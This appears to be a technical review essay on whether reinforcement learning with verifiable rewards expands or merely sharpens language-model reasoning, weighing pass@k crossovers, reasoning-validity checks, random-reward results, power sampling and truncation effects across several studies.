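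Yue and colleagues subtract the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256 and call the result the sampling efficiency gap. On the Omni-MATH test, the gap is between 41 and 45 points for all six algorithms (taking GRPO at 150 steps). They conclude that models trained with existing methods are far from solving on the first attempt everything the base model can solve.

The table gives less support to the claim that reinforcement learning narrows a model. Three of the six algorithms marginally raised pass@256 on Omni-MATH, and all six did on MATH500. The clear loss came with longer GRPO training, which lowered pass@256 on Omni-MATH by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on the test problems. The model was overfitting to a small training set, which may have caused much of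 the narrowing.

### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can solve a problem by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 per cent chance of giving the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model that reasons badly but varies its answers could overtake a trained model this way.

Yue and colleagues read solutions to check whether correct answers came from valid reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they took the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts and read every solution with a correct answer. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of 30. Among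 the hardest of these, the base model had a valid solution for five of six, with a seventh unclear, and the trained model for four of six.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, June 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its chain of thought (CoT, the written reasoning) and its answer are correct. It uses the pass@k formula but replaces the number of correct answers with the number of fully correct attempts. If two of ten attempts have the right answer but only one of them also has correct reasoning, pass@5 is 0.78 and CoT-Pass@5 is 0.50.

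They applied CoT-Pass@K to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-32B, which was trained from that model. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each one three times. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

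The other tests showed less benefit from training. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model found valid solutions within a few attempts, so training could add little. On Minerva, the trained model was no better than the base model. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because Minerva contains many physics problems and free-form answers, while DAPO-32B trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The models for which Yue and colleagues reported a 9-point gap had also trained only on mathematics, so that gap may partly reflect the difference in subject between training and test.

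Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours valid reasoning whenever valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose half of a model's attempts are valid and reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while the flawed half reach it 20 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.55, so in large groups the valid attempts have an average advantage of about +0.7 and the flawed ones about −0.7. Training therefore improves the reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. This is compatible with sharpening, since the model must already produce some valid attempts.

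The reliability of the CoT-Pass@K result depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues reported results for solutions that passed at least one, most or all of the three checks, and confirmed some of the hardest judgments by hand. Requiring all three checks to agree removes random errors, but the judge may make the same mistake each time. Its instructions also listed missing steps as an error, so some of the base model's valid solutions may have failed because they were brief. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of 1,247 tokens per AIME 2024 response for the base model Qwen2.5-32B and 6,908 for DAPO-32B.

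A careful human reader is probably more reliable than the judge on any single solution, but Yue and colleagues checked only six or seven AIME problems by hand, after removing the easiest to guess, and they used a smaller pair of models. Their checks establish that base models sometimes solve very hard problems by valid reasoning, but not that the base model would still score higher on AIME if lucky answers did not count. The judge's verdicts suggest that it would not. The objection about lucky answers largely does not apply to the programming results.

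### From the measurements to a bound

Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model bounds the trained model's reasoning ability. This is a stronger claim than a crossover in pass@k, and it depends on several premises.

One assumption is that a few hundred attempts reveal what a model can solve. A valid solution does prove that the model can produce it, but a model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The evidence that the base model can already solve a problem is therefore stronger than the evidence that the trained model can no longer solve it.

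The bound also requires the starting model to solve every problem that the trained model solves. Checking this takes lists of solved problems, because the curves show only averages. The lists contain no exceptions on AIME 2024 and one in programming, but they cover only a few dozen problems. Separately, a later statistical re-test of the curves casts doubt on whether they cross at all.

Even if the same problems are solvable, the trained model might solve them in a new way. Yue and colleagues addressed this with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

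PPL(y | x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})),

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model would write exactly this text every time. For two AIME 2024 problems, they took 16 responses each from the base model and the trained model and computed their perplexity under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range of the base model's own, so they looked like things the base model would typically write.

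Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is an average that can hide a decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token response depends on an insight expressed in one token, to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity by only 1.4 per cent, so the response would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never get past that point. The test shows that the trained model writes in a style familiar to the base model, but not that every step was within the base model's reach.

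The last premise is that these training runs represent RLVR in general. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods. They think these methods mainly make known solutions more frequent because the pre-trained model guides all exploration. It produces sensible attempts often enough for some to be rewarded, but most attempts that differ from its usual outputs are nonsense and get no reward. Yue and colleagues suggest better exploration, longer training and repeated interaction with an environment as possible remedies.

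"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" also compares reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with distillation, which is SFT on solutions from a stronger model. The version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning had a much higher pass@k than the original model at every k, whereas the RLVR version beat the original only at small k. Model size was therefore not what limited the RLVR version. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning method, because the distilled model was trained on solutions from a much stronger model, while the RLVR version received feedback only on whether its own attempts were correct.

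### Problems gained and lost

In *The Invisible Leash* (July 2025, since revised), Wu and colleagues count gains and losses by sorting problems according to whether the model solved them at least once only before reinforcement learning, only after it, both times or neither. They drew up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other subjects, including science, programming and factual questions. Nearly all the starting models had already been through SFT. ProRL, a model with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

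| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (256 attempts, mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

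Losses exceed gains in every row. Some of both are inevitable, because a model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one sample and not in the next. If training had no effect on rare successes, gains and losses would be about equally common. A split of 48 to 175 would practically never arise by chance, but 16 to 23 or 83 to 104 easily could. The evidence for a net loss is therefore strong for the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models and weak for Phi-4 and OLMo-2.

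Guessing inflates some of the losses. On AIME 2024, version 1 of ProRL solved 83.3 per cent of the problems within 8,192 attempts each, while its starting model solved 93.3 per cent, a difference of three problems. With that many attempts, random guessing would almost certainly find the answer to any AIME problem. Another 26 of the 163 losses were factual questions, which a model that varies its answers can also get right by chance.

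The starting model often wrote correct answers to puzzles in a form that the checking program rejected, so Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and converted the answers before scoring.

On the puzzles, how ProRL compares with its starting model depends heavily on the number of attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96 per cent of the puzzles at the first attempt and its starting model solved 12 per cent, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. On a task of counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28 per cent to 4 with one attempt, but the starting model led by 40 per cent to 30 with 1,024. A planning task called boxnet was an exception, as ProRL still led by 49 per cent to 35 after 16,384 attempts.

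A more even comparison, between SFT and DAPO, also supports the distillation result. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method on the same dataset and made 256 attempts per problem. SFT kept or raised coverage on all six mathematics tests, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, the starting model's pass@256 was 63.2 per cent. SFT raised it to 66.9 and DAPO lowered it to 55.2, although DAPO had the higher pass@1 (40.8 against 36.0 per cent).

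Rewarding correct answers does not in itself cause such losses. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised update that raises the probability of correct responses to one problem while changing the model as little as possible. This update multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. If a common solution has a probability of 0.009 and a rare one 0.001, and the update raises their total from 0.01 to 0.5, they rise to 0.45 and 0.05. Pass@k can therefore only rise, at every k. A solution with zero probability stays at zero, but a rare one may become likely enough to be sampled. The losses must come from how real training differs from this ideal. For instance, real training learns from a few samples, and an update on one problem can change the answers to another.

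Wu and colleagues also distinguish token-level entropy, the usual average over next-token choices, from answer-level entropy, which measures how much the final answers vary across 32 attempts at a problem. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

| Model | Accuracy before and after, per cent | Token-level entropy | Answer-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
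| DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |

Answer-level entropy fell in every case, but token-level entropy rose for ProRL and DAPO-32B. These models became less predictable from token to token but still converged on fewer answers. A developer who watches only token-level entropy during training could therefore miss the convergence.

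Answer-level entropy can fall because a model becomes more accurate, so a drop is not always a loss. If a model is right half the time and spreads its errors evenly over eight wrong answers, the entropy is 1.73. If it becomes right 80 per cent of the time and its errors stay just as varied, the entropy falls to 0.92. Much of the drop in the table probably reflects better accuracy. The measure also cannot distinguish between different methods that lead to the same answer.

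### Changes inside the model

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) directly examines what training changed in the model, which counting solved problems does not reveal. Du, Tang and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on activity from 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run, so that a given feature meant the same thing throughout. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text.

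The model was an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Over 600 steps of mathematics training, only about ten features changed substantially, most of them in the layers nearest the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas, while those that weakened responded more to the objects and units in a problem.

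Du and colleagues then strengthened the growing features in the original model without training it. The share of responses with both a correct answer and the required answer tags rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. When they ignored the tags, the share of correct answers was 27.5 per cent originally, 33.3 per cent with the intervention and 30.8 per cent after reinforcement learning. The short run had mainly taught the model to present answers it could already find.

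Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy ignoring format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which Du and colleagues call a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Their scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems, so the gain is about 13 more correct answers and could be considerably smaller or larger if the experiment were repeated.

They also examined 29 grade-school problems that a mathematics-oriented Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. "Wrong" here means wrong in a single response generated by always choosing the most probable token. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but its pass@1 on these problems was 23.5 per cent, so 64 attempts should nearly always be enough. The result shows that most such corrections need no new ability, but problems this easy were very unlikely to reveal one.

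Simple elicitation explains much of the improvement from reinforcement learning on easy problems, and a smaller part on harder ones. Putting solved examples in the prompt raised the original model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, close to the 76.0 per cent it reached after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, only about a third of the way to the trained model's 61.4. Du and colleagues also found features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Switching them off lowered its accuracy, but activating them in the original model recovered little of the gain.

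### Random rewards

If a reward carries no information about correctness, any improvement must come from what the model already has. Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

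It is surprising that random rewards have any effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Each response is then as likely to lose probability as to gain it, and the average update before clipping is zero. One explanation is that clipping biases the updates towards responses the model was already likely to give, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. Other researchers doubt that this bias is large enough to explain the effect.

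Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given 60 per cent of each problem's text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* avoids training problems from the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this cannot remove test answers that the model had already memorised. Memorised answers would also raise the pass@k of Qwen base models on older tests such as MATH-500, which Yue and colleagues use in their comparison.

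Random rewards also help models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train models on prompts that gave an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and put the answer on a marked line, followed by random tokens in place of a problem. This raised an OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Because the training contained no mathematics problems, it must have brought out abilities that the model already had but had failed to show.

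Clay and colleagues tested whether the outcome depends on the training prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied conversations. The mathematics problems raised its mathematics scores, while the conversations barely changed them on one test and lowered them on another. With OLMo 3, training on the conversations eventually destroyed performance in every subject they measured. Training on the mathematics problems lowered the model's GSM8K score from 86 to about 32 per cent but left its general knowledge and instruction-following nearly intact.

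Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards help only if the prompts are narrow and the model already strongly favours correct answers. On this view, training reinforces whatever the model tends to say. The Qwen results fit this view, but the OLMo result is puzzling, because a model that is right 86 per cent of the time should benefit from reinforcing its usual answers. The two sets of prompts differed in size as well as subject. They do not think reinforcement learning is limited to existing behaviour, because in a separate experiment, rewarding partial matches taught a model a sentence it had almost never produced.

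Results with random rewards are therefore more useful as a warning about measurement than as a model of how RLVR normally works. If a model starts with an unused ability or a memorised answer, its gain on an old test is weak evidence of what it learned from the reward.

### Matching the gain without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, a better way of sampling from the untrained model should achieve the same result. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

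This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model begins with A 60 per cent of the time and then chooses evenly among six continuations, so each complete response beginning with A has a probability of 0.1. It begins with B 40 per cent of the time, always with the same continuation. Sharpening the first token alone with a power of 4 makes the model choose A about 84 per cent of the time. With the same power, the power distribution chooses B about 98 per cent of the time, because B leads to the most probable complete response. The power distribution therefore favours openings that lead to a highly probable complete response over more common openings whose probability is spread across many responses.

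Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly for long texts. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response and accepting or rejecting each change according to its probability under the model. Their method uses no training and no check on the answers, yet it matched and sometimes exceeded the single-attempt performance of a model trained by reinforcement learning. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives MATH500 and the science test GPQA as examples.

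The method uses much more computation for each answer, though faster versions reduce the amount. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrate the rewriting where the model is uncertain. They report speedups of up to 12.6 times and a score of 75.8 per cent on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Power-SMC* (2026), which develops many candidate responses in parallel, matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 comparisons.

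*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) later found a much larger gap between power sampling and reinforcement learning. Power sampling with the original settings raised pass@1 on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, but the models trained with reinforcement learning were still about 8 to 12 points ahead. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 9.6 to 13.8 per cent, hardly more than the 13.3 per cent from always choosing the most probable token. Sampling can evidently reproduce more or less of the gain depending on the models compared.

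The remaining gap does not prove that the trained models found new solutions. Power sampling favours responses that the base model considers likely, whether or not they are right, while the reward in RLVR depends on correctness. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a correct but rare solution more frequent, whereas power sampling would suppress it. The base model would still produce such a solution given enough attempts, so it would count towards the model's pass@k at large k.

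## Whether pass@k curves really cross, and what makes them cross

Crossovers in pass@k are the main evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, but at large k the curve often depends on a few problems. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested whether published crossovers are larger than chance would produce, then looked for their cause in individual problems.

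### A drop of one problem in thirty

A small result from Verma shows why the number of problems matters. On 30 mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop means the model solved 19 problems instead of 20.

Another set of 64 attempts could easily have reversed this result. A model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average will still fail all 64 more than a third of the time. The ten problems that the original model never solved also stayed unsolved after training, which Verma treats as the decisive sign of sharpening. But zero out of ten only rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, that training made more than about a quarter of such problems solvable. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result, while acknowledging that 30 problems do not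 give a tight confidence interval.

### Testing the whole curve

Let D(k) be the trained model's pass@k minus the starting model's on the same problems. A crossover means that D(k) is positive at some k and negative at a larger one. Papers often plot a separate error bar at each k, but these cannot establish a crossover, because neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts. If the test happens to include a few problems that suit the starting model, D(k) will be too low at k = 100 and at every value nearby. A long stretch below zero is then hardly more convincing than a single point. Searching 128 values of k for a loss also makes it more likely that one will be found by chance.

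Yang's method computes how much each problem contributes to D(k) at every k, then multiplies each problem's deviation from the average by a random number that is the same at every k. Repeating this 4,000 times shows how much the entire curve would vary with a different sample of problems, which gives a band that should contain the whole true curve 95 per cent of the time. Yang counts a crossover as supported only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

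Yang applied this test to nine public models on 1,000 mathematics problems, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per attempt. Yue and colleagues had used four of these models as evidence of sharpening. In the measured scores, all four fell behind their starting models between k = 25 and k = 74. The band supported a crossover for only one, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and only from k = 114, by less than a tenth of a point. That crossover was no longer supported after correcting for the number of models tested.

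The other crossovers may still be real. At 128 attempts, the three larger Qwen2.5 models trailed by 1.7 to 2.5 points, about as much as two models whose crossovers Yang confirmed on other problems. The test often misses losses of this size. Yang estimates that with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, it would have only a 21 per cent chance of detecting the apparent loss in ProRL, the model with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning.

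Adding problems helps more than adding attempts. For a similar model, DeepScaleR, a test with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts at each would detect the loss 88 per cent of the time at a strict threshold, compared with 49 per cent if the same total number of attempts were spread over 1,000 problems. Extra attempts make the estimate for each problem more precise, but they provide no information about how the two models compare on other problems.

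### Attempts that run out of space

An attempt that reaches the length limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, so a short limit penalises the model that writes more. Yang compared DeepScaleR with its starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, on the same 1,000 problems at three length limits.

| Token limit | Starting model's attempts cut off | DeepScaleR's attempts cut off | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Crossover |
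|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | None up to k = 64 |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | Visible, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | Supported |

More than half of DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model at 8,000 tokens came from the starting model reaching the token limit before it finished. The limit also hid the crossover, because it cut off attempts in which the starting model would have found correct solutions.

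In programming, a short token limit had the opposite effect. At 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both had a higher pass@1 than their starting model, with no clear evidence of a loss at larger k. A limit of 2,000 tokens cut off half of the starting model's attempts and 61 to 82 per cent of the trained models', and both trained models then scored below the starting model at every k up to 64. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) likewise found that too low a limit substantially reduces the measured accuracy of models fine-tuned on R1's reasoning.

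A developer who cannot raise the length limit can still check whether a result holds in the worst case. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions. Because the GRPO models hit the limit more often, the paper counted every truncated GRPO attempt as wrong and every truncated attempt from the other method as correct. GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. The paper draws no conclusion from the differences on unfamiliar problems, where 20 to 55 per cent of GRPO attempts hit the limit.

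A higher token limit does not always solve the problem, because some attempts would never finish. The pre-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B model hit the limit on 78 per cent of attempts at 8,000 tokens and 77 per cent at 32,000. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found similar truncation rates at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens for DeepScaleR's starting model, so most of its attempts cut off at 32,000 would probably not have finished with twice as many tokens.

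### Two models that cross and two that do not

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data, and gave four models 128 attempts at each problem with a limit of 32,000 tokens. All four started from models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, so "before" in the next table means after SFT but before RL.

| Model | Pass@1 before and after | Difference at k = 128 | First falls behind |
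|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.60 → 0.68 | −2.0 points | Between k = 11 and k = 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.60 → 0.72 | −2.1 points | Between k = 12 and k = 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 0.74 → 0.80 | +0.8 points | No supported loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.74 → 0.78 | −0.1 points | No supported loss |

The ranges in the last column come from the bands. DeepScaleR's band is above zero up to k = 10 and below zero from k = 61, so the true curve must first go negative between those two values.

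The starting model for the two smaller trained models still hit the length limit on 7.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.7 per cent or less for the trained models. This cannot have caused the trained models' loss at large k, since truncation only lowers the starting model's score. Yang recalculated the comparison assuming that some of the starting model's truncated failures would have become correct with more space. DeepScaleR's crossover remained supported until that share exceeded 83 per cent. Above that, its loss at large k was even larger, but its lead at small k was no longer certain.

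The pass@k curves for the two 7-billion-parameter models may cross at a larger k. When Wu and colleagues sampled many more attempts, both models lost more problems than they gained, although that test also covered subjects other than mathematics.

### Why equally hard problems drift apart

Yang found that problems with the same success rate before training often have quite different rates after it. This contradicts a common explanation of the crossover, that training makes easy problems easier and hard problems harder, because then the rates should stay similar. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. If the success rate on the second problem had not changed, the chance of 128 failures in a row would be less than one in a million.

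This pair is extreme, but the pattern is general. Yang used a single curve to predict the success rate after training from the rate before it, and 38 per cent of ProRL's results fell outside the range that should have contained 95 per cent of them. Tests on all 20 datasets, including some with programming problems and models from other families, rejected a single curve.

This kind of spread lowers pass@k even when pass@1 rises. A problem with a success rate of 0.01 has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, but at 0.0001 the chance is only 2.5 per cent. Suppose two problems both start at 0.01, and training moves one to 0.80 and the other to 0.0001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.01 to 0.40, while average pass@256 falls from 0.92 to 0.51. The first problem's pass@256 was already 0.92, so it could not rise enough to make up for the loss on the second.

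*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) had already proposed that training pushes success rates apart in this way. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows this in a small model trained on GSM8K with GRPO, whose success rates on individual problems moved towards 0 or 1.

Yang tested how much of the crossover comes from spread by replacing each problem's result with the average for problems of the same initial difficulty. This removed ProRL's crossover but only moved DeepScaleR's from k = 23 to k = 51, so part of DeepScaleR's loss must come from the hardest problems getting slightly worse on average.

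The distribution of the model's wrong answers could be one source of spread in success rates. Suppose a model answers each of two problems correctly 20 per cent of the time. Its errors on the first are spread evenly over 80 different answers, while its errors on the second are all the same answer. If training squares every probability and rescales them to add up to 1, the success rate rises to 83 per cent on the first problem and falls to 6 per cent on the second. Rewarding correct answers does not close this gap, because it multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on both problems. Yang derives a general formula for this effect. The effect occurs only if training sharpens the model's existing preferences in addition to rewarding correct answers, because in the standard theory without that sharpening, problems that start with equal success rates keep equal success rates.

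*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on strategies that many problems share. Suppose a model uses strategies A and B equally often, and A solves 70 problems out of 100 while B solves only the other 30. Every problem then has a success rate of 0.5. Training favours A because it earns more reward. Once the model uses A 90 per cent of the time, the success rate is 0.9 on the problems A solves and 0.1 on the rest. Pass@1 has risen from 0.50 to 0.66, but pass@16 has fallen from almost 1 to 0.94.

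Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, any rise in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. Without that condition, the result can fail. In another of Liu's examples, a mixture of two specialised strategies has success rates of 96, 94 and 50 per cent on three types of problem, and a third, more general strategy has rates of 96, 96 and 100 per cent. Moving to the general strategy raises pass@1 without lowering the success rate on any type, although each specialist is still the best at one type.

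Even when every gain comes with a loss, a crossover is certain only if the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success. Liu still concludes that reinforcement learning cannot expand the set of problems a model can solve. That conclusion follows largely from the assumption that the list of strategies and each strategy's success rate on each problem never change. The theorem does not cover a model that learns to carry out a strategy better or combines two strategies into a new one.

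### Problems stuck on one wrong answer

With 128 attempts per problem, D(128) is the number of newly solved problems minus the number lost, divided by the total number of problems. DeepScaleR gained 12 of the 1,060 problems and lost 33, and ProRL gained 11 and lost 33. Each model therefore lost about 3 per cent of the problems. In Yang's other comparisons with a visible crossover, the share lost was around 2 per cent.

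Yang reports that the crossovers disappear when these lost problems are removed from the test. At k = 128 this is true by definition, because only gains remain. A better check removes the 33 hardest problems that the starting model solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results. After that removal, both curves still crossed in the measured scores, although DeepScaleR's loss at 128 attempts shrank from 2.0 to 0.3 points.

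Some of the 33 losses are probably bad luck. The starting model had solved 16 of DeepScaleR's lost problems only once, and a problem with a success rate of 1 in 128 goes unsolved in another 128 attempts about 37 per cent of the time. Other losses persist even with much more sampling. Yang kept sampling the 22 problems that ProRL had lost in an earlier test, and 13 were still unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

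On the problems it no longer solved, DeepScaleR tended to repeat the same wrong answer. The most common wrong answer made up 51 per cent of attempts on a typical problem of this kind, compared with 32 per cent on similarly hard problems that it still solved. In about half of the cases where the starting model also favoured a wrong answer, it was the same one. DeepScaleR seldom failed because it ran out of space or left out the answer format, since over 99 per cent of its attempts on the problems it no longer solved ended with a properly marked answer.

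One of these problems is to find the volume of a cube after removing a region around each corner. Neighbouring regions overlap slightly, and ignoring the overlap gives 89/125 instead of the correct 179/250. The starting model produced the correct answer once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR produced 89/125 in 125 of its 128 attempts. One of its attempts includes the observation that two regions share a point, but then the conclusion that they probably do not interfere.

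Yang also took nine problems that ProRL persistently failed and gave it the beginning of a correct solution from the starting model. With the first 128 tokens, none of 288 continuations succeeded. With 2,048 tokens, 6 of 256 did, and with 4,096 tokens, 44 of 256 (17 per cent) did, though 32 of those 44 came from a single problem and five problems stayed at zero. ProRL evidently doesn't go wrong only in the opening lines. The median correct solution was 5,813 tokens long, so the difficult step may often have come after the first 4,096 tokens, which Yang describes as nearly the entire solution. To show that training caused these failures, Yang would also need the starting model's success rate from the same openings.

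How training produces these failures is less clear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that on borderline problems, a model can commit to a wrong approach before it has sampled one of its rare correct attempts. Yang similarly suggests that GRPO strengthens a common wrong answer when no attempt in a group succeeds, but such a group gives GRPO no learning signal. Nearly all the test problems were absent from the training data, so the failures must have come from training on other problems. Liu's explanation of shared strategies fits this better, since a shortcut that earns rewards on many training problems would also become more common on a test problem where it fails.

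A model can also gain and lose many problems during training, but the total shows only the net change. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems through training and found that some unsolved ones became solvable within 256 attempts, while a larger number of solved ones were no longer solved. When the model trained only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests.

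### GRPO and SFT up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in their data, length of training and starting point, so Yang also trained five models from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates on a pool of 8,000 problems, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 attempts. One of these four had a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. The fifth model used SFT.

The test had 3,000 new problems. Yang sampled 256 attempts at each, then 4,096 fresh attempts at the 700 problems that at least one model had solved eight times or fewer. The rest were easy enough to count as solved at larger k.

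| Training | First k behind the starting model | Difference at k = 4,096, in problems | 95% band at k = 4,096, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −10 | −1.0 to +0.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −17 | −1.2 to +0.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −16 | −1.2 to +0.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker penalty | 216 | −14 | −1.1 to +0.2 |
| SFT | Never | +24 | +0.2 to +1.4 |

All four GRPO models fell below the starting model near k = 200 and stayed below it. The uncertainty band supports a crossover only for groups of 8, somewhere between k = 95 and k = 791. The agreement between the four runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share a starting model and a set of test problems. The losses at large k are very small compared with the gain at k = 1, which was 23 points for groups of 8.

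The first 256 attempts were not enough to predict these results. Yang's model, fitted to those attempts, predicted that GRPO with groups of 4 would be slightly ahead of SFT at k = 4,096, but SFT was ahead. Problems with success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 will both usually show no success in 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, a language model has a 98 per cent chance of solving the first and a 4 per cent chance of solving the second. Claims about pass@k for k in the thousands therefore require at least that many samples.

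Yang trained the SFT model for three passes, or 132 updates, on the 1,405 problems in the pool that came with reference solutions. Yang elsewhere calls this data rejection-sampled, which would mean that a model generated the correct solutions. Aphale and Liu found harm from long SFT after up to 5.8 passes over one set of reasoning, followed by GRPO. Yang's run was shorter and stopped after SFT.

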